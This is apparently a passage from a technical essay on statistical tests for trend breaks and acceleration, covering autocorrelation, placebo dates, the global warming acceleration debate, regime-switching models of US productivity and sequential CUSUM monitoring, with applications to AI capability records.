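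Perron and Chun (2011), in *Comparisons of Robust Tests for Shifts in Trend*, simulated both procedures on many kinds of series. The Perron–Yabu test had more power overall. The weighted average had false alarm rates further from the intended level, except when the noise contained a moving-average component, in which part of each shock carries over for a fixed number of observations. Perron helped design the Perron–Yabu test, but Doornik designed neither. In *Testing for Breaks in Trends with an Application to Fertility*, Doornik (2022) considers the weighted average simpler to use but also less good at controlling false alarms under permanent shocks. Doornik also warns that if the analyst allows for too few breaks, the remaining bends in the trend resemble persistent noise, which can shift all the weight onto the differences and greatly reduce the test's power.

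Neither procedure can do better than a test designed for the true kind of noise, so the figures of nine and 63 observations still apply as rough lower limits. Short records also make it hard to estimate α or λ. After an analyst removes a straight line from a dozen observations, the correlation between neighbouring deviations averages about −0.17 if the noise is independent and 0.34 if the series is a random walk, but it varies by chance by roughly 0.25 in either direction. A cutoff halfway between the two averages would misclassify about one series in six. METR's list of record-setting models since 2023 is about this long. For such a series, it is safer to report the tests on levels and on differences side by side, and to treat a break that appears only in levels as a possible product of permanent shocks.

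### Shocks that fade slowly

Most real noise lies between the extremes. In the simplest model, a fraction φ of each deviation carries over to the next observation, and a new independent error adds to it. Each observation then partly repeats the one before, so the record holds less information than its length suggests. In a long record, n observations are worth about

n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

independent ones when the analyst estimates an average, or anything else that changes slowly over the record, such as a bend. With φ at 0.5, for example, 60 observations are worth 20. The ordinary F statistic assumes that there are 60, so when there is no break it comes out about three times too large. A cutoff of 3.84 then works like a cutoff of 1.28, and chance alone exceeds that about a quarter of the time.

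| Share carried over, φ | Effective size of 60 observations | Inflation of F | False alarm rate, 5% test at one known date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 40 | 1.5 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 3 | 26% |
| 0.8 | 7 | 9 | 51% |

The usual remedy is to use "heteroskedasticity and autocorrelation consistent" (HAC) standard errors, which account for correlations in the residuals when estimating the variance. They only partly solve the problem. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, simulated steady growth over 672 months and tested each series for acceleration with HAC errors at a nominal 5% level. The false alarm rate was 7.5% even with independent noise, and rose to 10% with φ at 0.5, 21% at 0.9 and 31% at 0.95. AI records are far shorter, and these corrections generally work worse in short samples.

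A better remedy is to build the same dependence into the simulated series that set the cutoff. The wild bootstrap described earlier multiplies each residual by its own random number, which destroys any correlation between neighbouring residuals. Vera-Valdés instead used one random sign for each block of ten consecutive months, which preserved most of the correlation. The false alarm rates of a procedure that tested many sample lengths at once fell from about 10% to about 6%.

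An analyst can also create autocorrelation by processing the data. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asked whether a single general factor explains why AI models that do well on one benchmark do well on others. He took 22 models with scores on the same four benchmarks, added them one at a time in order of release, and after each addition recalculated the share of variation in scores explained by the strongest common factor. He then applied a CUSUM test, which detects a change from a long climb or fall in the running total of deviations from the mean. Compared with 10,000 random reorderings, the sequence showed a change in early 2024 (p = 0.004). The p-value for the ratio of the strongest factor to the second strongest was below 0.001.

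But each value in this sequence uses all the models behind the previous value plus one more. For a simple average of independent observations, the values after 15 and 16 models would have a correlation of 0.97. Reordering the finished sequence breaks up that dependence, so the test compares a smooth series with jagged ones, and smooth series produce larger running totals whether or not anything changed. Krakauer cautions that the windows overlap and that the permutation test does not separate a trend over time from a structural change. The reported change comes after 11 of the 22 models, near the middle, where strongly persistent noise tends to produce false breaks. A sounder test would simulate scores for 22 models with an unchanging factor structure, pass them through the same growing windows, and count how often the CUSUM was at least as large as the one reported.

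### Placebo dates

Simulated cutoffs depend on a model of the noise. An analyst can reduce that dependence by running the same test at placebo dates, when nothing relevant happened. If most placebo dates give a test statistic at least as large as the one at the date of interest, that statistic is no evidence of a break there, whatever its p-value.

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Coupled-NeuralHP*, ran a placebo check on the relation between US publications of AI patents and Google searches for AI topics. They took each month of 2022 as a candidate break and compared one model fitted to the surrounding 24 months with separate models for the 12 months before and after. A positive score means that the separate models did better. Four of the months contained milestones: the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, the White House's AI Bill of Rights, and ChatGPT. The other eight served as placebos.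 The average score was −2.09 for milestones and −2.26 for placebos. February, a placebo month, ranked first, and ChatGPT's month ranked 11th of 12. DALL-E 2's month ranked second, which contradicts the accompanying text's claim that no milestone was in the top three.

These data concern patents and public attention, so the result has no bearing on whether AI capabilities sped up in 2022. The design also had little chance of confirming a break. Any one milestone would score higher than all eight placebos by chance one time in nine, and reaching the 5% level takes at least 19 placebo dates. The windows of neighbouring months also overlap almost completely, so if ChatGPT did cause a break in November, the placebo months around it would score highly too and the milestone would not stand out. Placebo dates are therefore more informative when they are well away from the suspected break, but a short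 AI series may not have any that far away.

### Smooth acceleration

Gradual acceleration can also produce a false break, even in a series with almost no noise. If growth speeds up a little every month, two straight lines fit better than one, and with enough data the improvement becomes statistically significant.

Vera-Valdés proved how general this problem is. Let s be the share of the RSS that disappears when the analyst replaces one line with two separate ones. The F statistic is then

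F = [(n − 4)/2] × s/(1 − s)

If growth is constant, s shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and F stays within its usual range however long the record becomes. If the trend is an accelerating curve, the line fitted to the later part is steeper than the line fitted to the earlier part, wherever the split falls. A single line cannot match both slopes, so s stays above a fixed positive number at every candidate date, and F grows without limit as the record lengthens. The probability that the test reports a break therefore approaches one, although no break occurred. The theorem requires noise that fades. It covers trends proportional to any power of t above 1, as well as t·log(t), whose growth rate rises more and more slowly.

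For a quadratic curve without noise, s is 94% when the split falls at the midpoint and 56% when it falls 15% of the way through. In the smooth curve from the first section, growth starts at 0.12 a month and rises by 0.005 every month. With monthly observations and the usual scatter of 0.20, a test for a joined bend at the midpoint gives an F of about 7 after two years and about 46 after three. A value of 4.3 would be significant, so the test can report a break after only two years of smoothly rising growth.

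Rejection therefore shows that growth was not constant, but not that it changed on a particular date, and the estimated date may not correspond to any event. For a quadratic curve, the best-fitting bend is always in the middle of the record, which is also where permanent shocks tend to produce one.

A curve and a bend are hard to tell apart, even when the analyst fits both and compares them. Once the analyst has removed a straight line, a quadratic term and a bend at the midpoint have a correlation of 0.97. In the ten-observation example, where the test found a bend at the fifth observation, a quadratic curve leaves an RSS of 0.070, against 0.055 for the bend. The bend fits better, but it has one more quantity to estimate, its date. After the penalty for that quantity, the two models' BIC values differ by 0.1, which is too little to favor either model. The curves that researchers have fitted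 to AI capability scores are often just as hard to tell apart.

Waiting for more data helps more. If growth changed once, at month 12, the estimated break date should stay near month 12 as new data arrive. If growth follows a quadratic curve, the estimate will be near month 12 after two years, month 18 after three and month 24 after four. An analyst can check for this drift by repeating the fit on longer and longer stretches of the record, although with few observations the estimated date will also move by chance.

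### The dispute over global warming

Climate scientists have had the same argument about a much longer record. Global temperature has risen since the 1970s, and they disagree about whether the rate of warming has increased again since then. In 2024 Claudie Beaulieu and colleagues fitted changepoint models to four temperature records that ran from 1850 to 2023. In most of them they detected no change in the warming rate after the 1970s, even with the record heat of 2023. They also calculated that the rate would have to increase by at least 55% for their method to detect the change. It could therefore have risen by 40% without their noticing, so they concluded that a surge was not yet detectable but did not rule one out.

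Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf (2026) reached the opposite conclusion with data that extended to 2024. They first removed the estimated effects of known influences such as changes in the sun's output and El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific that temporarily raises global temperature. They fitted a quadratic curve and a series of connected straight lines to the adjusted data. They found significant acceleration with more than 98% confidence and dated the change to 2013 or 2014.

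The extra year of data explains only part of this disagreement. If warming sped up at the start of 2014 and the record begins in 1970, extending the record from the end of 2023 to the end of 2024 raises the expected t-statistic for the slope change by about 12%. An exceptionally warm final year can raise it by more than that, but its unusual warmth might be noise.

Removing known sources of variation has a larger effect. Vera-Valdés tested five temperature records from 1970 to 2025 for curvature, using t·log(t) and quadratic terms, with and without controls for El Niño and solar variation. In one of the records, GISTEMP, the controls raised the t-statistic for the t·log(t) term from 2.3 to 4.2, because they reduced the scatter, which made the estimate more precise, and because the estimated acceleration was larger. With the controls, acceleration was significant in all five records at cutoffs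 that allowed for autocorrelation.

That was a single test on the full record. To find out when acceleration first became detectable, Vera-Valdés ran the test on data from 1970 to 1990 and reran it after adding each later month, for a total of 432 tests per dataset. The table gives the results for the t·log(t) term with the controls, first at the ordinary 5% level and then with a block bootstrap that held the chance of at least one false alarm across all 432 tests to roughly 5%.

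| Temperature record | Significant from, uncorrected | First significant, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GISTEMP | March 2016 | September 2023 |
| NOAA | May 2017 | July 2023 |
| ERA5 | December 2017 | July 2024 |
| HadCRUT | December 2019 | not by the end of 2025 |
| Berkeley Earth | July 2023 | not by the end of 2025 |

Without the controls, no test in any of the five records was significant after the correction, and the smallest p-value was 0.28. Beaulieu's team and Foster and Rahmstorf may therefore both have reported their results correctly. In 2023, the evidence was just beginning to emerge, and only in some records after analysts removed the known variation. If warming did speed up in 2013 or 2014, confirming it took about ten more years of data.

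The evidence is stronger for acceleration than for any particular shape. The quadratic curve fits all five records better than t·log(t), by 8 to 22 points of BIC, but the 95% bands of the two forecasts overlap at every date up to 2050. When Vera-Valdés estimated the shape of the curve from the data, only GISTEMP remained significant in the full record, at exactly 0.050. A discrete change around 2013 also remains possible, because he tested for curvature but did not compare it with a break.

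The result also depends on the starting year. With data starting in 1955 or 1960, all five records show significant acceleration, but with data starting in 1975, only NOAA does. The earlier starts include a mid-century period of little warming, so the tests may be detecting the well-established change of the 1970s rather than a recent one. Similarly, extending a METR series back from 2023 to 2019 adds observations, but a significant result may then reflect a change that happened years before the one being tested for.

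## Regime-switching models and the record on US productivity

The tests described so far treat a break as a single event and measure the evidence that it happened. A regime-switching model instead estimates, period by period, the probability that a series is growing at one rate rather than another. Economists have applied such models to US productivity for more than twenty years, and some have rerun them on the data available at earlier dates, which shows how long a method can take to detect a change that almost everyone later accepts.

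### A growth rate that switches

Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, supposed that a series shifts occasionally between different growth rates and that the analyst never observes the shifts directly. The simplest version has two regimes:

growth in month t = μ + shock

Here μ is the slow growth rate when the hidden regime is slow and the fast rate when the regime is fast. Because the equation describes growth rather than the level, every shock permanently changes the level. The model is the random walk with drift from the first section, except that the drift can change. In Hamilton's full model, part of each deviation from the mean growth rate also carries over to later periods.

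The regime follows a Markov chain, so the chance of a switch depends only on the current regime and not on how long it has lasted. If a regime continues into the next month with probability p, it lasts 1/(1 − p) months on average, or 50 months when p is 0.98.

The analyst estimates the growth rates, the size of the shocks and the switching probabilities together by finding the values that make the observed data most likely. When Hamilton did this for US national output after the Second World War, the two regimes were growth and contraction. They matched the business cycle well enough for him to propose the model as an objective way to define recessions. A typical recession permanently lowered the level of output by about 3%.

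### One step of the filter

Each new observation changes the probability of each regime. Suppose a series grows by an average of 0.099 log units a month in the slow regime, doubling every seven months, and by 0.173 in the fast regime, doubling every four. The monthly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.15, and each regime has a 98% chance of continuing into the next month. Last month the probability of the fast regime was 5%, and this month the series grew by 0.25 log units.

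1. Predict. Before using the new figure, allow for a switch. The probability of the fast regime becomes 0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.068.
2. Weigh by likelihood. Growth of 0.25 is closer to the fast average than to the slow one. Relative to its peak, the normal curve has a height of 0.877 at that point under the fast regime and 0.603 under the slow one. Multiplying by the predicted probabilities gives 0.068 × 0.877 = 0.060 for fast and 0.932 × 0.603 = 0.562 for slow.
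3. Normalise. Divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to one: 0.060/(0.060 + 0.562) = 0.096.

Growth was one standard deviation above the slow regime's average, yet the probability of the fast regime rose only from 5% to 9.6%. The prediction step accounted for 1.8 percentage points of that increase.

If growth next month is 0.30, the same steps raise the probability of the fast regime to 17.8%. Because regimes tend to persist, the new figure also raises the probability that the series was already in the fast regime the month before, from 9.6% to 15.1%. The 17.8% is a real-time probability, which uses only the data up to the month in question. The 15.1% is a retrospective probability, which uses later data as well. A chart of retrospective probabilities often shows a sharp switch close to the true date, even when nobody could have recognised the switch until years later. Only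 real-time probabilities, calculated from figures as they stood at the time, show how quickly a model detects a change.

### How long the evidence takes to build up

The waiting time is easier to calculate in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of the fast regime divided by the probability of the slow one. If d is the difference between the two growth rates and σ is the standard deviation of the shocks, a month's data add

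(d/σ²) × (growth − midpoint of the two rates)

to the log-odds. Once the series is in the fast regime, this averages d²/(2σ²) a month, which is 0.074²/(2 × 0.15²), or 0.12. Moving from a probability of 5% to one of 95% takes 5.9 units, so it takes about 48 months. If the shocks are half as large, each month adds four times as much and the wait is about 12 months. Both figures assume that the analyst knows the two growth rates and the size of the shocks, and that switches are rare enough to ignore.

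These are averages, and individual cases vary widely. After 48 months of fast growth, the probability of the fast regime is still below 50% about one time in five. The time needed also depends on the starting probability, and an analyst who initially gives the fast regime a 1% chance needs about 62 months to reach 95%.

The wait is long because the shocks are permanent. If the same scatter of 0.15 were temporary noise around a known trend line, the analyst would need only about five months of data to raise the probability of a bend at a given date from 5% to 95%. Measuring more often does not help when shocks are permanent, because two half-months of growth together contain the same information about the growth rate as one whole month.

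Requiring a move from 5% to 95% is also stricter than requiring statistical significance. If the date of the change and the old growth rate are known, a test at the 5% significance level has 80% power to detect the same change after 32 months.

If regimes are short, the filter may never settle on one. With p at 0.98, as in the worked example, the prediction step pulls the probability back towards 50% every month. Once the probability is above about 87%, this step lowers it by more than an average month of fast growth raises it, so it reaches 95% only after an unusually strong run. An analyst who expects frequent switches will react sooner to a new regime but be less certain of it afterwards.

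### Growth rates without precedent

In Hamilton's model a series can return to a regime it has left, so every recession helps to estimate how fast output falls in the next one. A technological change may never reverse, and for that case Siddhartha Chib proposed in 1998 a chain of regimes in which the series can stay in its current regime or move to the next, but never go back. Each regime has its own growth rate, for which the analyst specifies a range of plausible values in advance. *Markov Switching* (Song and Woźniak, 2021) covers these change-point models, Hamilton's model, and a model that leaves the number of regimes open.

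A two-regime model trained on past data forecasts poorly when growth reaches an unprecedented rate, because it has to assign every observation to one of the two rates estimated from that data. If growth speeds up to a doubling every two months, the model with doubling times of seven and four months raises the probability of the fast regime from 5% to 95% in about eight or nine months. This is much sooner than in the earlier calculation, so the model is good at detecting the acceleration. But it still forecasts a doubling every four months, which makes its forecasts a year ahead too low by a factor of eight.

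An intermediate growth rate causes the opposite problem. The rate implied by a doubling time of five months is almost exactly halfway between the model's two rates, so each month of data adds less than 0.01 to the log-odds on average. For decades, the model would assign neither regime a high probability, even though growth had risen by 40%.

Chib's version can fit a new rate but has to estimate it from the observations since the change. With monthly shocks of 0.15 and a true doubling time of four months, the 95% interval after a year runs from 2.7 to 7.8 months, which still includes the old doubling time of seven months. After four years it runs from 3.2 to 5.3 months. The range of rates the analyst allows in advance therefore strongly influences early results.

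### Testing for a second regime

A model with two regimes always fits at least as well as a model with one. The usual check is a likelihood ratio test, which compares twice the difference between the models' log-likelihoods with a chi-squared distribution. That comparison is invalid here for two reasons.

If there is only one growth rate, the switching probabilities do not affect the fit, so the data contain no information about them. Estimating them amounts to trying many values and keeping the best, much as a sup-F test tries many break dates. Also, when the two growth rates are equal, moving them slightly apart does not change the likelihood to a first approximation, and the likelihood lacks the curvature there that standard theory relies on.

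Econometricians have offered several solutions:

- Bruce Hansen showed in 1992 how to calculate an upper bound for the p-value by treating the likelihood as a random function of the unknown parameters. The method is slow and cautious. Applied to Hamilton's own model of US output, it could not reject a single regime.
- René Garcia derived the large-sample distribution of the likelihood ratio in 1998. His cutoffs are well above the chi-squared ones, although the derivation sets aside the problem of the flat likelihood.
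- Jin Seo Cho and Halbert White dealt with the flat likelihood in 2007 by testing a simpler alternative, in which the series draws its regime afresh at each date. The price is that the test ignores persistence, which is the main thing that distinguishes a lasting change in growth from a few unusual months.
- Marine Carrasco, Liang Hu and Werner Ploberger published a test in 2014 that requires fitting only the one-regime model. It looks in that model's errors for the patterns that switching would leave behind, and a bootstrap supplies the cutoffs.

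The last of these papers also found that small differences between recurring regimes are unusually hard to detect. Detecting a difference half as large takes about 16 times as much data when regimes recur, compared with about four times as much for a single break partway through a record.

With a short record, a bootstrap is again the most practical approach, this time with artificial series simulated from the one-regime model. Each fit has to be repeated from several starting values because the likelihood can have more than one peak.

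### Why productivity data are slow to reveal a change

Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew in the United States by nearly 3% a year from 1948 to 1973, by 1.5% until the mid-1990s, by about 3% until the mid-2000s, and then slowly again. Kahn and Rich (2006), in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, note that quarterly growth, at an annual rate, has a standard deviation of nearly 4 percentage points. Growth was negative or above 5% in 43% of quarters.

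Their estimates of the two growth rates, 2.9% and 1.3%, can be used to repeat the earlier calculation. If all the quarterly variation came from independent permanent shocks, a quarter's data would add 1.6²/(2 × 4²) = 0.08 to the log-odds, and moving from 5% to 95% would take about 18 years. Evidence accumulates between four and five times as fast in the AI example. Some of the quarterly variation in productivity is temporary noise, so the actual time should be shorter than 18 years. Even so, the same two economists had concluded in *Tracking the new economy* that productivity data alone provide too little evidence of regime changes.

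Kahn and Rich added real pay per hour and real consumption divided by hours worked, which, according to economic theory, should follow the same long-run trend as productivity. Their model splits each series into a shared trend, a shared business cycle and its own noise, and only the growth rate of the trend switches. Hours worked help to identify the cycle. Adding share prices, which should respond quickly to a change in growth, mostly made the regime probabilities more erratic.

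Even this model relies on few past switches, since the US record contains only three between 1947 and 2019. If switches occur at random and at a constant rate, three in 73 years is consistent with averages as different as one every eight years and one every 118 years.

### Recognising the slowdown of 1973

*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the estimates of long-run growth that official bodies and forecasters published at the time. The US president's Council of Economic Advisers put the trend for the whole economy at 2.8% in early 1970. It lowered the figure to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. The full adjustment therefore came about six years after the slowdown, and academic economists did not begin to agree that growth had slowed until the late 1970s. Many economists believe the delay contributed to that decade's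 inflation, because policymakers overestimated how fast the economy could grow and kept interest rates too low.

### Recognising the revival of the 1990s

Forecasters were also slow to recognise the next change. The table shows, in percent, what they believed early in each year and how much productivity grew in the previous year.

| Early in | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
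| Growth in the previous year, first figures | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Growth in the same year, 2004 figures | 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Long-run estimate, Congressional Budget Office | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Long-run estimate, Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Long-run estimate, Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

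The largest increases came in 2000, three to five years after the revival began. But the data available to forecasters in early 1997 suggested that productivity growth had slowed. The official estimate of growth in 1996 was 0.7% in January 1997 and 2.5% two years later.

Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduces how the forecasts changed. Each year, the forecaster moves the estimate of long-run growth 11.5% of the way towards the latest year's growth. After a lasting change in growth, the estimate covers half the distance to the new rate in a little under six years. The rule closely matches the survey's path, including its turning points, when applied to the figures available at the time. With the revised figures, it gives a steady rise from 1996 that no forecaster reported.

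Revisions also explain roughly two-thirds of the jump in 2000, when the rule's estimate rose from 1.4% to 1.9%. The newly published growth of 2.8% for 1999 would have added only 0.16 points by itself. The rest came from changes to the figures for earlier years, partly because statisticians had adopted new methods for measuring output.

The regime-switching model does better on the same episode. Kahn and Rich reran it on the data as published each August. The model's estimated probability of fast growth rose distinctly with the 1998 data, and by 1999 the results nearly matched those calculated with hindsight. Kahn and Rich date the change to 1997, so they count this as detection within two years.

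There are two reasons to treat that figure with caution. First, the model was designed after the revival, when it was already known that growth had alternated between two rates and which other series had moved with it. An economist in 1998 would have had to choose this model out of many without that knowledge. Second, the starting date is uncertain. Murray (2017) reviewed the literature in *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* and found a consensus for the end of 1995. The model gives a later date because it classifies growth in 1996 as cyclical. Measured from 1995, the delay is three to four years. Some of the studies Murray reviewed let the growth rate drift instead of jumping, and they estimate that it rose from the early 1990s. Ordinary break tests have little power to detect such slow drift.

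### What break tests found in the same data

The 1990s revival was hard to detect with conventional tests even years later. According to Murray's review, Luca Benati applied the Bai–Perron method to data through 2005 and dated a break in business-sector output per hour to late 1995. He found no break for the nonfarm business sector, although the two sectors cover nearly the same activity. Another team found no break in the nonfarm series even with data through 2007, ten years or more after the revival began.

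Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, used productivity in manufacturing and durable goods to demonstrate modern structural-break tests. According to Murray, Hansen dated the break to April 1994 in monthly data and to 1997 in quarterly data. The paper appeared at least four years after either date.

The breaks are hard to detect partly because growth after the revival was similar to growth before 1973, a pattern that a test for a single break tends to miss. Edge and colleagues tested for one break in nonfarm productivity from 1948 to 2003 and obtained a p-value of about 10%. Fernald (2005), in *Trend Breaks, Long-Run Restrictions, and Contractionary Technology Improvements*, also could not reject the hypothesis of no break in favour of a single break. But his double maximum test did reject it at the 5% level, and his best model had breaks in early 1973 and early 1997.

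### A false alarm that was right

The slowdown of the mid-2000s was a fairer test of the regime-switching model because it came after the model was built. In mid-2005, weak growth in real pay began to raise the probability of the slow regime. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then revised pay growth upwards, and by November 2006 the probability was below 5%. Kahn and Rich called the earlier rise a brief false alarm and expected productivity growth to stay near 3%.

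The warning proved correct, as Kahn and Rich (2011) recount in *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed*. In August 2007, new revisions lowered productivity growth over the previous three years, and the model suddenly gave a high probability that slow growth had begun in 2004. In 2009 productivity seemed to grow by more than 6% as the economy recovered from recession, and the probability of the slow regime began to fall. By June 2011 it was only about 0.4. That August, another set of revisions took more than half a percentage point off annual growth over three years, and the probability rose to 0.9, seven years after the slowdown began.

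*Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), an update of the model published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, gives a more favourable account, in which the model detected both this slowdown and the revival of the 1990s within about two years. It compares estimates made each August. The August 2006 estimate shows a distinct fall in the probability of fast growth, and the August 2007 estimate confirms it, but the comparison omits the reversal of November 2006. The delay was one, three or seven years, depending on whether the analyst counts to the first warning, the first confident result or the last reversal.

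The filter treats each figure as final, so its probabilities leave out the risk of revision. Unlike ordinary noise, a revision can change several years of data in the same direction at once, which can move the probability further in a day than years of new observations would. This happened again in late 2024. The August data still pointed to slow growth, but in November, after a revision that reached back to 2018, the probability of the fast regime stood at 41%. The revision had raised annual growth since 2019 by only 0.21 percentage points for productivity, but by 0.28 points for consumption and 0.35 for pay. *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* also notes several earlier false signs of a change, mostly around major economic turning points such as the 2007–2009 recession.

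Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026), in *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, found no strong evidence yet of a shift to fast growth, although they compared the mixed signals to those that preceded the 1990s boom. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, reported growth of 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. That is almost exactly halfway between the Cleveland model's two rates of 1.3% and 3.0%, so it hardly changes the odds that growth has shifted to the faster rate.

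### Growth breaks across countries

The record of US productivity growth is one of the longest and best measured in economics. Development economists look for changes in national growth using annual data that often cover only 40 to 60 years, from countries whose economies fluctuate more than that of the US. Sabyasachi Kar, Lant Pritchett, Selim Raihan and Kunal Sen argued in 2013 that the Bai–Perron tests have so little power in such data that they miss many large, genuine changes.

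A calculation supports them. Suppose that a country's annual growth has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points and rises by 2 points halfway through a 40-year record. Twenty years after the change, income is almost 50% higher than it would have been without it. If the analyst knows the date of the change, a test at the 5% level detects it about 35% of the time. If the analyst must search for the date, using the sup-F cutoff of 8.86 from the earlier table, the statistic at the true date exceeds the cutoff only 8% of the time. The statistic can also exceed the cutoff at a neighbouring date, so the power of the search is somewhat higher than 8%.

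Kar and his co-authors responded by dropping the significance test. They used the Bai–Perron procedure only to find the best-fitting candidate dates, with at least eight years between breaks. They then kept a candidate as a country's first break if growth changed by at least 2 percentage points. For later breaks, the threshold was 3 points if the change was in the opposite direction to the previous one and 1 point if it was in the same direction.

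A size threshold finds many more breaks but does not control the rate of false alarms. If annual growth has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points and the underlying growth rate never changes, the averages of two neighbouring eight-year periods still differ by more than 2 points about 32% of the time. Choosing the break dates that fit best makes such differences even more common. A size threshold can be reasonable for compiling a list of growth episodes to study, since a few false entries do little harm. It is much less suitable for deciding whether a particular country or technology has begun to grow faster.

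## Watching for a change as data arrive

Each new AI model adds a data point, and repeating a break test with the new data adds another chance of a false alarm. Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996) pointed out in *Monitoring Structural Change* that an ordinary break test, repeated at every new observation, will eventually indicate a break even in a series that never changes.

### The cost of repeating a test

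Suppose the analyst knows the old trend and the size of the noise around it, and the noise is temporary, independent and normally distributed. After each new observation, the analyst averages all deviations from the trend since monitoring began and tests at the 5% level whether that average differs from zero. If growth never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm rises as follows.

| Tests so far | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
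|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm | 5% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 32% | 37% |

The false alarm rate rises more slowly over time because successive tests share most of their data, but it never stops rising. The test statistic will eventually exceed any fixed cutoff, by the law of the iterated logarithm. At four record-setting models a year, 20 tests take five years, and by then the 5% test has a false alarm rate of 25%.

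In closed-end monitoring, the analyst commits to an end date and can correct for repeated testing with a single higher cutoff. For 20 tests, raising the cutoff from 1.96 to 2.67 standard errors brings the overall false alarm rate back to 5%. Open-end monitoring has no planned end, so the analyst must either accept occasional false alarms and control how often they occur, or use a cutoff that keeps rising.

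### Page's CUSUM

E. S. Page took the first approach in 1954 with the CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method for industrial inspection. It adds up the evidence for a change and starts again from zero whenever the total would become negative:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + score(t))

The score is the log-likelihood ratio of the new observation, the amount a month's data added to the log-odds of fast growth in the two-regime example. With that example's growth rates of 0.099 and 0.173 and monthly shocks with a standard deviation of 0.15, the score is 3.29 × (growth − 0.136). The table applies the rule to eight months of growth figures.

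| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.12 | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Score | −0.05 | −0.61 | 0.21 | −0.18 | 0.37 | 0.54 | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| CUSUM | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.43 |

The score averages −0.12 a month before the change and +0.12 after it, so the total stays near zero and then climbs. Without the reset, the negative scores from a long period of slow growth would pile up, and fast growth would have to cancel them before the total could rise above zero. The last month at zero also gives a rough estimate of the break date, here just after month 2.

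The analyst reports a change when the total reaches a threshold. The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, which is the average time until the first alarm if nothing ever changes. In this example, a threshold of 2.34 gives an average run length of about 120 months. The total is now 1.43, and at the fast regime's average score it would take another eight months to reach the threshold.

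A test that gives one false alarm every ten years on average would still produce an alarm within the first five years in more than a third of series without a change.

### The shortest possible delay

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, asked how quickly any method could detect a change while keeping false alarms this rare. He measured the average delay in the worst case, with the least favourable break date and the least favourable data before it. When false alarms are very rare, the shortest achievable delay is approximately

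ln(average time to a false alarm) / (information per observation)

The information per observation is the average score after the change, which is 0.12 a month in this example. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains intuitively that a detector has to accumulate ln(average time to a false alarm) units of evidence, and each observation supplies a fixed amount on average. With an average of one false alarm every ten years, the formula gives a detection delay of ln(120)/0.12, or about 39 months.

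However, the formula is asymptotic: its relative error vanishes only as false alarms become extremely rare. At one false alarm in ten years, it far overstates the delay. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that the CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure, so its delay is the shortest achievable by that measure. The table compares the formula's delay with the CUSUM's, which is calculated using a standard approximation.

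| Average time to a false alarm | Lorden's formula | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 39 months | 16 months |
| 100 years | 58 months | 33 months |
| 1,000 years | 77 months | 52 months |

The gap stays close to 25 months, so it matters less as the delays get longer. An analyst who sets the threshold at ln(120), or 4.79, waits about 36 months on average but gets a false alarm only about once in 140 years.

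The table also shows that making false alarms much rarer adds relatively little delay in detecting a change. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the general rule that the average time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. Here, raising the threshold by one unit makes false alarms roughly three times rarer and adds about eight months of delay.

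These delays assume that shocks are permanent, and they would be much shorter with temporary noise around a known trend line.

Lorden's result also assumes that the analyst knows both growth rates. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) extends the bound to cases where both are uncertain. The information per observation then depends on the distance between the new behaviour and the closest behaviour that still counts as unchanged. If the analyst knows only that the old doubling time was between six and eight months, a new doubling time of four months has to be distinguished from one of six months rather than seven. The information falls to 0.074 a month, and the delay given by the formula rises from 39 months to about 65.

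### Boundaries that widen with time

Chu and colleagues took the second approach, which limits the chance that a false alarm ever occurs. The analyst first fits a model to T historical observations, then adds up the errors of its one-step-ahead forecasts as new data arrive. The alarm sounds when the absolute value of this sum, divided by the standard deviation of the noise, exceeds

√(t × [ln(t/T) + 2·ln(1/α)])

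Here t counts all observations so far, including the history, and α is the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The typical size of the sum grows with the square root of the number of forecasts. The boundary grows slightly faster because of the logarithm, so when α is 5%, the sum for a series without a change has a 95% chance of never crossing it.

The drawback is a long delay in detection, which grows the later the change comes. With the same growth rates, a 48-month history and a known old rate, the average path of the sum crosses the 5% boundary after about 53 months if growth speeds up as soon as monitoring starts. If growth speeds up five years later, the crossing comes about 74 months after the change, because the boundary has widened in the meantime and the sum has not grown on average.

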